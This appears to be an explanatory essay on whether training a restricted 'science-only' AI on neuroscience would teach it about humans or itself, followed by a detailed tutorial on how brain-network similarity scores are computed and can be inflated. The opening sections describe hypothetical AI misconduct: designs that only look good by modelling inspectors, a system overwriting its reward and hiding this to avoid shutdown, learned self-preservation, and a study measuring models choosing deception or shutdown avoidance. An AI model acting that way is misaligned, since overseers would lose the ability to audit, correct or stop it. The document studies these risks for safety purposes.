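# Would learning neuroscience teach a restricted AI about its own cognition?

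## What a science-only AI is meant not to know

Developers train a restricted AI only on chosen technical subjects, so that it lacks models of humans, itself, or both. AI safety researchers have argued for such systems since at least 2019. They reason that a machine can predict how proteins fold or prove theorems without knowing how people reason or what it is, and that this ignorance makes it safer. Neuroscience fits badly into this plan because, although it is a technical science with obvious medical uses, it studies the organ that produces human behaviour, and many of its papers now compare the brain with artificial neural networks, the kind of system the AI is.

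Suppose a laboratory wants an AI that helps find treatments for Parkinson's disease but has no model of humans or of itself. The staff include organic chemistry in the training data and leave out novels and chat logs. The system can hardly do without neuroscience. But alongside the papers on dopamine neurons, the staff find many reporting that the numbers inside a language model predict brain activity in people reading the same sentences. Whether they can include those papers depends on which risks the lab is worried about.

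The lab could probably exclude a chosen subject from the AI's training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from language models' training data almost word by word. The filtering worked better on larger models, and their largest models did about as well on medicine as ordinary models trained with a 7,000th of the computing. But medical content is easy to find because it has its own vocabulary. Knowledge of people would probably be harder to remove because it appears in nearly everything people write.

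### The case for leaving people out

The argument comes mainly from *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019). The paper uses "human model" to mean any model a system learns of what people want, what they approve of, or how they think and behave.

Their main worry is about checking the AI's work. Suppose a very capable AI designs a mass transit system for a new city. Engineers run it on invented city data and look over the designs, which come with metrics and supporting arguments and seem reasonable. If the AI knows about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good is probably good, because the AI had no other way of making it look good. But if the AI also has an accurate model of what engineers approve of, a design may look good only because it fits that model.

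Suppose, for illustration, that half of the candidate designs are good and that good ones always pass inspection. If one bad design in ten also passes, then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%, of the designs that pass are good. If knowledge of the inspectors lets eight bad designs in ten pass, the figure drops to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or 56%. The engineers have then learned almost nothing from the inspection, because 50% of the designs were good to begin with.

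Kumar and Garrabrant say the engineers lose an independent audit here. They compare it to a test score, which shows less about a student's knowledge if the student has studied past tests instead of the material. Keeping the AI ignorant of people does not fully restore the audit, because engineers who repeatedly reject flawed designs and repair the system still select for systems whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant admit this, but think this selection pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a system that optimises against a model of its judges.

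They also worry about programming errors. A system whose objective has the wrong sign does less harm if the objective concerns puzzles than if it concerns human welfare. Only a small change would turn a system that predicts people well into one that manipulates them, since it could use the same psychological knowledge to find the mistakes they make and the loopholes they overlook.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a training plan of this kind, called STEM AI. Developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internals, to check that its reasoning is limited to these problems. Hubinger lists curing major illnesses among the possible benefits, though that is hard to treat as a purely abstract problem.

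The safety researcher Rohin Shah has questioned how useful such a system would be, using an argument about information. Of all the things an AI could do, people want very few, and each bit of information about what they want halves the possibilities. An AI with enough bits to be helpful has, in effect, a model of people. This seems a better argument about personal assistants than about chemistry. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is useful without any such model, and Shah himself has cited it as science done without human modelling. He doubts that anyone can train general scientific reasoning this way, when learning to reason from human examples is so much easier. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly concede that even a puzzle carries traces of the people who designed it, and that a transit system is for people to ride on.

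Hubinger raises a different drawback. STEM AI cannot help with alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, because that work requires thinking about people and AIs. It would give the world powerful technology that makes further AI easier to build, without showing how to make it safe. Hubinger suggests pointing the system at technologies that might help indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation, the copying of a brain into software, but this requires a great deal of neuroscience.

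In a recorded conversation in February 2021, Garrabrant and Shah discussed how human oversight can itself teach a system about humans. People can train a system on its results alone, or they can also judge how it reached them. Judging the process seems safer, but it teaches the system a good deal about the judges, because its reasoning has to satisfy them. Shah guessed, with a number he said he had made up, that such feedback might increase the information about humans in a physics system tenfold but make a negligible difference in a sales system, which would already have plenty. A lab that wants its AI ignorant of people may therefore have to give up one of the better ways of supervising it.

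Garrabrant replied that ignorance makes another kind of supervision possible. Overseers may one day be able to tell a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. Garrabrant had no hope that they could tell a system that models people innocently from one that models them in order to manipulate them, and so proposed ruling out all thinking about people, which overseers might be able to detect. Shah was more hopeful about oversight and thought the science-only route far less likely to work. He also worried more about that route for systems far beyond human ability, which could learn about people quickly once they had a reason to.

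Garrabrant's version is the one that causes trouble for the lab, because Parkinson's disease falls on the boundary between what the AI may and may not think about. How a circuit of human neurons learns from reward is physiology, but it is also part of why people act as they do. An overseer who notices the AI thinking about it will have a hard time deciding whether that thought is allowed.

### Why the self is a separate matter

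A system can model itself without modeling people. A factory robot, for example, tracks the position of its own arm but has no model of the workers on the shift. The reverse is at least conceivable. Byrnes (2019), in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, imagined a system that reads the whole internet, including material about people, but has no concept of "me". Such a system is appealing because, without a notion of itself, it is supposed to have nothing to preserve or promote.

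*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a design called Scientist AI, describes one way self-knowledge could do harm. In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's actions, and the training procedure makes high-scoring actions more likely. The score is a number in a computer's memory. A simple system associates high scores with good work and keeps doing it. A system that understands reinforcement learning, and knows it is being trained this way, could conclude that overwriting the number would give it a higher score than any task. People would stop it if they noticed, so it would have a reason to hide the plan and to keep them from switching it off. According to the paper, this takes a high level of understanding of computing and machine learning. A system that lacked this understanding, or didn't believe it applied to its own training, would not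 arrive at the plan by this reasoning.

That story depends on the AI's goals as much as on its knowledge, and Scientist AI tries to remove the goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) starts from the theoretical argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to preserve itself. The paper's predictor only estimates how probable statements are, and its training doesn't use anything that happens after it answers. It still models people, including liars, and even forecasts the effects of its own outputs. If this reasoning is right, an AI could safely know what it is as long as it has no goals.

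But their safety proof depends on assumptions about training, and one central component exists only as a list of requirements. A cautious lab might therefore also want to limit what the AI knows. The 2025 design has similar redundancy, since it restricts both a system's goals and its means of acting, although removing either should be enough for safety.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also describes how a model could acquire self-preservation without understanding itself. A model trained to continue human text learns to imitate people who want to go on living, and may act as if it wants that too. This risk comes from text such as novels and chat logs, and hardly at all from papers on dopamine neurons.

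### Three kinds of self-knowledge

"Self-knowledge" covers different things, and neuroscience affects them very differently. One is knowledge of the kind, which means general facts about the sort of thing one is. A woman gains such knowledge when she reads that people who give up coffee get headaches. For an AI, it would include how language models process sentences.

She then looks at the jar in her kitchen, sees that she has been drinking decaffeinated all week, and realises that the article is about her. This is self-identification, which in an AI is the belief "I am a system of that kind".

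When she says on Wednesday that her head hurts, she says it because of the pain, so she has access to her own state. If she said it because the magazine predicts a headache by midweek, she would be guessing, even if she happened to be right. Similarly, an AI has access to its own states when its present internal states cause its reports about them, and it does not infer those reports from general knowledge.

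*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar boundary. It reserves "introspection" for access to internal states and prefers "self-modeling" for a model's correct predictions of how it would respond to some scenario. A model could make such predictions without access to its internal states if it knew how language models usually respond and believed that it was one.

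Some neuroscience papers contain general facts about networks, so they can directly teach an AI about the kind of system it is. To identify itself, the AI must also recognise that it is such a system. Its access to its own internal states depends on how those states feed into its reports, which a fact in a text does not settle. At every step of its judgement, the lab therefore has to ask whether general knowledge, self-identification or access is at stake.

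Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) show why in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch, varying only the material about AI systems. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The model with ordinary training data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. A model trained with most discussion of AI removed from its data did so 31% of the time. Adding invented documents about AIs that behave well, roughly 1% of the data, lowered the rate to 9% without any filtering.

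So what a model reads about AIs can change what it does. But the experimenters told the models in the prompt that they were AI assistants, so the training text only had to supply the expectations that went with that identity. The text also described how AIs behave when the stakes are high, whereas a paper that compares a network with the visual cortex describes layers and correlations. The result is therefore good evidence that stories about AI conduct affect how models behave, but weak evidence that neuroscience would.

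### Networks, recordings and brain areas

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. The units are arranged in layers, and an input such as a picture or a sentence goes through the layers in order. Activations are the numbers the units produce while the network processes an input.

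A language model's basic task is to predict the next word. The network gives a probability to every word that might come next, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word that actually follows. This training uses no brain data, which is why neuroscientists found it interesting that the network's activations predict brain activity.

Much of the human data comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for nerve activity. It locates activity to within a few millimetres, but a scan of the whole brain typically takes one to four seconds, according to the survey by Oota, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment*. A reader gets through several words in that time. Electrodes that surgeons lay directly on the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, track activity by the millisecond,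 but they cover only part of the brain and are used only in patients who need them for medical reasons, often epilepsy.

The visual areas lie at the back of the brain and along its underside. Signals from the eyes pass through them in a rough sequence, with early areas responding to edges and later ones to whole objects.

The language network is a set of frontal and temporal areas, mainly on the left, that respond selectively to language. Researchers find it by comparing brain activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* reports this comparison in 52 people under six task conditions. The comparison identified the same areas in each person's brain whatever the task. *The Language Network Reliably "Tracks" Naturalistic Meaningful Nonverbal Stimuli* reviews research that found little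 or no response in these areas to arithmetic, music, logic, computer code or reasoning about other people's minds. Researchers still dispute whether the areas also process meaning without words. The network's outer borders are also unsettled. In *The Extended Language Network*, Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026) used scans of 772 people to study language-responsive areas beyond the core, but nobody yet knows what those areas contribute.

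That selectivity is mildly good news for the lab. A language model that predicts activity in the language network resembles, at most, a part of the brain that processes language. An AI that reads papers on the resemblance should learn rather little about how people bargain, scheme or judge one another, and the worry is mostly that it would learn about itself.

### The order of the judgement

The lab first needs to find out how researchers score a network against a brain, because "predicts brain activity" can mean several things, and public rankings such as Brain-Score combine many tests. It can then look at the scores for vision and language and ask whether a high score means that the brain and the network compute alike. If it doesn't, the papers contain less of the knowledge the AI is meant not to have than their titles suggest. The next step is to check what the papers state about networks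 and how much of it a filter can remove. It makes sense to ask whether a model that has learned such facts would apply them to itself only after these steps. Argument alone will not settle that question, so the last step is to test the trained model.

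## How to score a network against a brain

When neuroscientists report that a language model predicts brain activity, they have fitted an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain responses from the language model's activations. The language model itself predicts only words. The brain score measures how well the predicted responses match recordings that the researchers kept out of the fitting. Most of the brain–network papers that the lab might admit report such scores, but a score of 0.75 can mean quite different things in different papers.

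### From a sentence to a correlation

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) scored 43 language models with a procedure that several later papers followed. Its main data came from an fMRI experiment that Pereira and colleagues published in 2018. Participants read short factual passages on topics such as animals, professions and musical instruments. Nine people read a set of 96 passages (384 sentences), and six read another set of 72 (243 sentences). Each sentence appeared for four seconds, and the scanner took one image in the four-second gap that followed. Participants read their set three times, and the researchers averaged the images to reduce noise.

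An fMRI image consists of voxels, small blocks of brain tissue with one measurement each. Schrimpf and colleagues kept the voxels in the language network. They ran the same sentences through each language model and recorded its activations, one layer at a time. The highest-scoring model was GPT2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 48 layers of 1,600 units.

A language model produces a new set of activations for every word or piece of a word, so researchers have to choose how to represent a whole sentence. Schrimpf and colleagues used the activations at the last word. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues added up the activations over all the words and got scores that were as good or better. Blood oxygen responds slowly to brain activity, so for recordings of people listening to stories, both groups paired each scan with the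 word heard about four seconds earlier.

A regression then gives every unit in the layer a weight for each voxel and predicts the voxel's response as the weighted sum of the activations. Schrimpf and colleagues found the weights using 80% of the sentences and used them to predict the responses to the other 20%. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the predicted and recorded responses, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. They did this five times, leaving out a different 20% each time. They took the median over each person's voxels, then the median over people, and divided the result by the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach on such noisy recordings. They reported the best-scoring layer for each network.

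Correlation ignores scale, so doubling all of a regression's predictions doesn't change its score. Feghhi and colleagues used a stricter measure, the out-of-sample R², which compares the squared error of the predictions with that of always guessing the average response in the training data. Badly scaled predictions can score below zero.

### Ridge regression and partial least squares

Training on 80% of 384 sentences means using about 307. A layer of GPT2-XL has 1,600 units, so the regression has about five times as many weights as training sentences. An ordinary regression can then fit the training data exactly, including the noise, in infinitely many ways, and most of those solutions predict new sentences badly.

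Ridge regression deals with this by penalising large weights. Let y be the list of one voxel's responses to the training sentences. Let X be the table of activations, with a row for each sentence and a column for each unit, and let w be the list of weights. Ridge regression picks the w that minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher sets. The solution is

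w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If λ is zero, this is ordinary regression, and with more units than sentences the inverse doesn't exist. Any λ above zero gives exactly one solution.

With a single unit, the formula reduces to the sum of the products xy divided by λ plus the sum of the squares x². If the products add up to 8 and the squares to 10, the weight is 0.8 without a penalty, 0.4 when λ is 10 and 0.08 when λ is 90. With many units, the penalty causes mild shrinkage for patterns of activation that vary a lot from sentence to sentence and severe shrinkage for patterns that hardly vary, where an ordinary regression would need huge weights and would mostly be fitting noise.

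Researchers usually choose λ by trying several values within the training data. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, tried seven values between 0.001 and 1,000 for each training set. If λ is too small, the model fits the training sentences very well but the test sentences poorly. If λ is too large, every prediction is close to the voxel's average.

A single λ can also make comparisons unfair. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether 1,600 activations predict anything that sentence length does not, and puts both into one regression. Sentence length is a single number and needs a large weight to have much effect, so it is penalized heavily, while the activations can have a large combined effect with small weights. Feghhi and colleagues therefore used banded ridge regression, which gives each group of predictors its own λ. A paper that uses plain ridge for such a comparison probably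 overstates the network's contribution.

Partial least squares handles the shortage of data by combining the units into a few summary patterns, picking those that vary most closely with the brain responses. It then fits the regression using only these patterns. The researcher sets the number of patterns instead of a penalty.

### The noise ceiling

Two scans of the same person reading the same sentence will differ, so even a perfect model could not predict either one exactly. The highest score such a model could expect is called the noise ceiling. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) shows that, for a correlation, this ceiling is the square root of the share of the variance that comes from the stimulus.

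Suppose a voxel's true responses to the sentences have a variance of 4, and the noise in a single reading has a variance of 63. Averaging three readings cuts the noise variance to 21. The stimulus then accounts for 4/(4 + 21), or 16%, of the variance, and the ceiling is the square root of 0.16, or 0.40. With twelve readings, the noise variance would fall to 5.25 and the ceiling would rise to 0.66, even though the voxel's true responses would be the same.

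Suppose an encoding model reaches a raw correlation of 0.30 under the ceiling of 0.40. As a ratio of correlations, its score is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the model explains 0.09 of the variance out of a possible 0.16, which is 0.56 of the explainable variance. Both figures are correct, but a reader who doesn't know which one a paper uses may think the model explains three quarters of the explainable variance when it explains a little over half.

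Schrimpf and colleagues divided each correlation by a ceiling, which was 0.32 for Pereira's data, 0.20 for a set of recorded stories and 0.17 for a set of electrode recordings. In their abstract they wrote of "explainable variance", but the share of explainable variance is the square of this ratio. The difference is small for GPT2-XL on Pereira's data, where the ratio is close to 1. On the stories, GPT2-XL scored 32%, which is only about 10% of the explainable variance.

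The public platform Brain-Score has used the other convention, at least for vision. An example in an older copy of its instructions has a raw correlation of 0.428, a ceiling of 0.749 and a final score of 0.326, which is the square of their ratio. An early paper on the platform, *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), defined its neural score as the median raw correlation.

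| What the score is | Value in the example | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Raw correlation | 0.30 | Parra; the 2019 Brain-Score paper |
| Ratio of correlations | 0.75 | Schrimpf and colleagues |
| Share of explainable variance | 0.56 | Brain-Score's older vision example |
| Share of all variance | about 0.09 at best | Feghhi and colleagues |

The ceiling is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the noise-free response. One method splits the repeated readings into two halves, averages each half, correlates the averages, and corrects the result because each average uses only half the readings. Noise in both halves lowers their correlation, whereas a perfect model's predictions would contain no noise. The corrected correlation therefore gives the share of variance that a perfect model could explain, and its square root is the highest correlation that model could achieve.

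Many researchers treat the corrected figure as the ceiling without taking its square root. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* includes a systematic analysis of the literature and reports that this is the most common interpretation. If the corrected figure is 0.64, the true ceiling is 0.80. An encoding model with a correlation of 0.60 has reached 75% of that ceiling, but a researcher who divides by 0.64 will report 94%.

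Schrimpf and colleagues estimated their ceiling from differences between people. They predicted one participant's responses from those of the others, repeated this with groups of different sizes, and extrapolated to an infinite number of people. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, tested this method on simulated recordings with a known ceiling and concluded that it underestimates the ceiling. The extrapolation assumes that predictions soon stop improving as people are added. Each extra person also adds predictors to the regression but no stimuli, which makes its predictions less reliable, and the extrapolation doesn't account for this.

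A ceiling that is too low makes every score too high. Maier and colleagues suggest that this may be why language papers so often report scores above 1, which should be impossible. They did not check the method directly on language data, since their real recordings were of people looking at pictures or watching television, but they list about ten language papers that use the method.

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) also divides its correlations by the same fixed 0.32, although it uses ridge regression with its own settings. A ceiling estimated with one regression may not suit another. Maier and colleagues recommend that researchers who have only a lower bound for the ceiling report an interval, from the raw correlation to the corrected one. If the 0.40 in the example were only a lower bound, the reported score would be "between 0.30 and 0.75".

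### Comparing similarities instead of fitting a map

Representational similarity analysis scores a network against a brain without using regression. The researcher works out which stimuli produce similar activity in the brain, does the same for the network, and compares the two patterns of similarity.

A researcher might use four sentences, about a violin, a cello, an otter and a beaver. For each of the six pairs, the researcher correlates the brain's responses to the two sentences across all the voxels and subtracts the correlation from 1. This gives a dissimilarity, which is 0 if the two responses have the same pattern. The researcher does the same with the network's activations across its units, then ranks the pairs from most to least alike.

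| Pair | Brain | Network | Rank in brain | Rank in network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| violin, cello | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| violin, otter | 0.8 | 0.6 | 5 | 4 |
| violin, beaver | 0.9 | 0.7 | 6 | 5 |
| cello, otter | 0.7 | 0.9 | 4 | 6 |
| cello, beaver | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| otter, beaver | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 6. Spearman's rank correlation for n pairs is 1 minus six times that sum, divided by n(n² − 1). Here it is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83. The instruments are close together in both systems, and so are the animals. The largest difference is for the cello and the otter, which rank sixth in the network and fourth in the brain, counting from the most alike pair. Researchers compare ranks because a dissimilarity of 0.6 between voxel patterns need not mean the same as 0.6 between patterns of units.

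Real scores are much lower. Pereira's 243 sentences make 29,403 pairs, and the best correlation Parra found on them, for networks trained on English stories, was 0.14.

The two methods can give different results for the same network. If a tenth of a layer's units behave like the brain's language network and the rest do not, a regression can give those units large weights and the others weights near zero. Representational similarity analysis counts every unit, so the other nine tenths may hide the resemblance. It does not fit weights that could raise the score, but Parra points out that it still responds to whatever structure dominates both sets of similarities, which may not be interesting. For example, two neighbouring sentences could look alike in the brain because the blood response is slow, and alike in the network because they share most of their preceding text.

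### Brain-Score

Separate papers are hard to compare because so many details are left open. Brain-Score standardizes many of these details by running submitted networks through the same tests, which first covered vision and now also cover language. It began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT. MIT Quest, a research initiative, now develops it with EPFL, the Swiss institute where Schrimpf teaches.

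Brain-Score's language documentation says that each test, called a benchmark, combines an experimental procedure, recordings of brains or behaviour, a metric and a ceiling. The platform presents the experiment's stimuli to the network, applies the metric and divides the result by the ceiling, so a score of 1 means the network matches the data as well as the noise allows.

To enter a network, a researcher uploads its code on the website or proposes it as an addition to the platform's public code. Automatic tests then check the submission and add it to the platform if it passes, according to Brain-Score's *Submission System*. Researchers can run only some of the vision benchmarks on their own computers and must submit the network to have it scored on all of them, according to Brain-Score's code page.

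The submitter must also commit to a layer for each brain region, which Brain-Score's *New Model Tutorial* describes as the main choice for a language model. This should stop a submitter from using layer 20 for one set of language recordings and layer 31 for another, but anyone can still try every layer on known data before submitting. Parra ran the platform's language code independently and scored all twelve layers of every network.

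The main language benchmark uses Pereira's 384 sentences. According to BERG's *brainscore_language*, the documentation of a library that simulates brain responses with Brain-Score's models, the benchmark software takes the activations from the submitter's chosen layer and uses partial least squares to map them onto the voxels of nine people. Each person contributes about 1,350 voxels from the left side of the language network, for a total of 12,155. Parra used the platform's code with ridge regression instead, so knowing that a paper used a Brain-Score benchmark isn't enough to know which map produced the score.

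The overall rankings need even more care. In the 2019 version for vision, the overall score was the average of four scores. Two measured how well a network predicted neurons in two visual areas of monkeys, one compared its choices with people's when naming objects, and one concerned the timing of the neurons' responses. A network could therefore climb the ranking by making choices more like people's, without predicting the neurons any better.

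### When the test data leak into the training data

Besides the map and the ceiling, researchers choose how to split the data, which has caused the most trouble, as well as which layer to report and which stimuli and voxels to use.

In Pereira's experiment, people read the three or four sentences of a passage eight seconds apart. The blood response to one sentence has not fully faded when the next appears, so neighbouring scans look alike whatever the sentences are about. Suppose researchers put a random 80% of the sentences into the training set. If a test sentence comes from a four-sentence passage, the chance that the other three are also in the test set is about 0.2³, or 0.8%. More than 99% of such test sentences therefore have at least one other sentence from their passage in the training set. A regression can score well just by predicting that a scan will resemble others from the same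 passage.

Feghhi and colleagues tested this by building predictors that contained no language. They made a table in which each sentence had a 1 in its own column. They then blurred the numbers within each passage, so each sentence also had smaller values in its neighbours' columns and zeros in the columns of other passages. The table recorded only which sentences were close together in time. With random splits, it predicted the language network better than GPT2-XL did on both sets of sentences, and it accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained on the 384 sentences and 63% on the 243.

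Holding out whole passages fixes this. The table of positions is then useless, because the columns for a new passage contain only zeros throughout training. GPT2-XL still predicts something, but its middle layers now score best, whereas with random splits they score worst and the early and late layers score best. The correlation between the two sets of layer scores is −0.93 for the 384 sentences and −0.76 for the 243, so a researcher asking which layers resemble the brain would reach nearly opposite answers depending on the split.

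Feghhi and colleagues list five earlier studies that split these data at random, including the one by Schrimpf and colleagues. That study's published figure shows the middle layers scoring best, but the scores Schrimpf and colleagues released have the pattern typical of random splits. Feghhi and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy.

Slow signals make the problem worse. In the recorded stories, scans were two seconds apart, and with random splits the table of positions explained over 100 times as much variance as GPT2-XL. With whole stories held out, GPT2-XL did no better than chance. The problem was smaller in the faster electrode recordings, where random and proper splits gave broadly similar layer scores, though the table of positions still accounted for 57% of what GPT2-XL explained with random splits.

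The problem also appears in other datasets. *LITcoder* (2025), which describes a software library for building encoding models, compares three kinds of split on two more fMRI datasets. Random splits gave substantially higher scores than splits into continuous blocks of time, and trimming the edges of the blocks lowered the scores further.

Maier and colleagues advise leaving gaps between the training and test blocks that are longer than the signal takes to fade. They also warn that filters which remove slow drifts can spread information across time, so researchers should filter the training and test data separately. Both precautions also apply when researchers estimate a ceiling by predicting one person's data from other people's, because that also involves fitting a regression, and a leak would raise the ceiling.

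Readers can often spot a leak from the methods section, which should state what the researchers held out. Holding out random sentences from a passage or random moments from a story suggests a leak. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) uses a safer split. It fits each regression on eight of nine scanner runs and predicts the ninth.

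### Layers, voxels and stimuli

Reporting only a network's best layer inflates its score, because a layer can come out best by luck. Suppose twelve layers are equally good and their scores differ only through independent noise. The highest score will then be, on average, about 1.6 standard deviations above the true value. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, but it grows with the number of layers and favours large networks. Schrimpf and colleagues checked for this by choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another. If a network's score falls sharply in this check, or its best layer changes from one part of the data to the next, the original choice was probably luck.

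Parra avoided the choice by deciding in advance to average over all twelve layers. On Pereira's 243 sentences, the networks trained on English stories had an average correlation of 0.12. The best layer of one of them reached 0.15, although up to 0.01 of the gap may come from a different way of averaging over voxels.

Choosing voxels has a similar effect. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) picks the best layer separately for every voxel, then keeps the quarter of voxels where different people's responses agree most. This is reasonable for comparing the two halves of the brain, which are treated the same way. But the paper's scores will be higher than those of a study that uses one layer and averages over the whole brain.

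The stimuli can matter more than any of this. The same English-trained networks from Parra had an average raw correlation of 0.33 on one set of 1,000 separate sentences, 0.17 on the electrode recordings, 0.12 on Pereira's 243 sentences and 0.05 on the recorded stories. But for the 1,000 sentences, the experimenters had averaged the responses of five people across the whole left language network, which removes a lot of noise. Dividing by a ceiling would make the four figures easier to compare, but the benchmark for those 1,000 sentences doesn't have one.

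## What networks predict in the visual cortex

Modern research comparing artificial neural networks with brains largely began with vision. The relevant visual areas, in order of processing, are V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Activity in IT distinguishes a chair from a face at almost any size or angle. By the early 2010s, researchers could predict fairly well how a neuron in V1 would respond to a new picture, but they could predict responses in V4 and IT much less well.

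### Networks tuned only to recognise objects

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) searched for networks that were good at recognising objects, then checked whether those networks resembled IT.

Two macaque monkeys viewed 5,760 images for a tenth of a second each. Every image showed an object from one of eight categories, such as boats, chairs, faces or fruits, against an unrelated natural scene. The objects varied widely in position, size and angle, which makes recognition hard for a machine, though people still manage it easily. Electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4.

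The candidates were convolutional networks, in which the same small filters scan every part of an image. The researchers generated about 2,000 of them at random and found another 2,000 by searching for settings, such as the number of layers, that improved recognition. Networks that recognised objects better also predicted IT better, with a correlation of 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among those tuned for recognition. The networks that recognised objects best predicted IT as well as a third group that the researchers had tuned on the IT recordings.

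Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network and tuned it on different objects, categories and backgrounds from those in the test. It matched human accuracy on the test images. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below the top predicted V4 best, at 51.7%, against 34.1% for the best of the other models. These percentages are squared correlations, so 48.5% corresponds to a correlation about 0.70 times the ceiling.

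This surprised people because the researchers had used brain data only at the end, to fit the regression. Many neuroscientists had assumed they would need to work out what neurons in the lower areas respond to before they could explain the higher areas. Yamins and colleagues proposed that evolution and development had shaped IT to recognise objects, so a network tuned for the same job ends up with similar responses.

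But the network's ability to recognize objects does not by itself explain why it predicts neural responses so well. As a control, they tested a hypothetical model whose only information was each object's category. It predicted IT responses better than chance but much worse than the network did, and it explained almost nothing in V4. An IT neuron's response depends on more than the category, and the network captured some of the rest because it processed images through a stack of filters to identify objects.

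### Which layer matches which area

These papers teach a reader about networks as well as monkeys. In the 2014 network, the lower layers could predict an IT neuron's response to an object only over a limited range of positions and poses. Higher layers responded more consistently to a category across such changes. For example, in a photograph of a dog, an early filter might respond to the slanted edge of an ear, while a unit near the top might respond to the dog wherever it stands.

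The same order appears in people. *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2014) used single layers of a network to predict fMRI responses from V1 up to an object-selective area near the top of the visual pathway, and found that the features became more complex along the way. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports that, in one standard network, the layer pool3 predicted V4 best and a higher layer, conv5_1, predicted IT best.

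This match depends on a network's training as well as its stacked layers. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks with the same architecture and different training. In most of them, V4 matched a higher layer than V1 did, but both areas matched the same layer in an untrained network and in networks trained on some simple tasks, such as finding edges. The order of learning may matter too. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues found that the representations image models learn last match the areas of human cortex that expand most during development.

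### When better recognition stopped helping

For some years, the obvious way to get a better model of IT was to use a network that recognised objects better. Researchers usually measured recognition by accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. An early comparison found a correlation of 0.92 between ImageNet accuracy and fit to IT, though the correlation was already weaker among the best networks.

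Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that the relationship had reversed. On three sets of IT recordings from the Brain-Score website, the fit had fallen as networks became more accurate. They then tested 135 networks on new recordings from two monkeys. They showed each monkey 14 photographs at many positions relative to its gaze, 256 for one monkey and 49 for the other, to map which parts of a photograph drove the neurons. The fit fell here too, and a network with 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons no better than one with 74.3%.

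The maps suggest a reason. The neurons responded to faces, to other objects and to things that usually accompany a face, but in the most accurate networks, the units that best matched those neurons responded strongly to the background. This would make sense if the background helps a network classify ImageNet photographs, as water might help it recognize a boat.

Linsley and colleagues then retrained six networks with an extra penalty for relying on parts of a picture other than those people had marked as important in an online game. These networks predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than all the others. Their architectures were standard, so the way developers train networks for accuracy seems to be a large part of the problem. The mapped recordings are narrow evidence, though, because they were made with 28 photographs and in patches of IT that respond especially to faces.

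Networks that researchers download ready-made also differ in many ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, therefore trained over 600 networks from scratch and varied the architecture, the size and the number of training images, from one per category up to the full set. They scored the networks on monkey recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and on whether they confused the same objects as primates do. With C as the computing used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, the fitted curves were

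brain score = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

On these curves, raising the computing from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations lifts the brain score from about 0.35 to 0.42 and the behavioural score from about 0.19 to 0.39. With unlimited computing, the behavioural score would approach 1, while the brain score would stop at 0.48. (That figure covers several areas, so its resemblance to the 48.5% from 2014 is a coincidence.)

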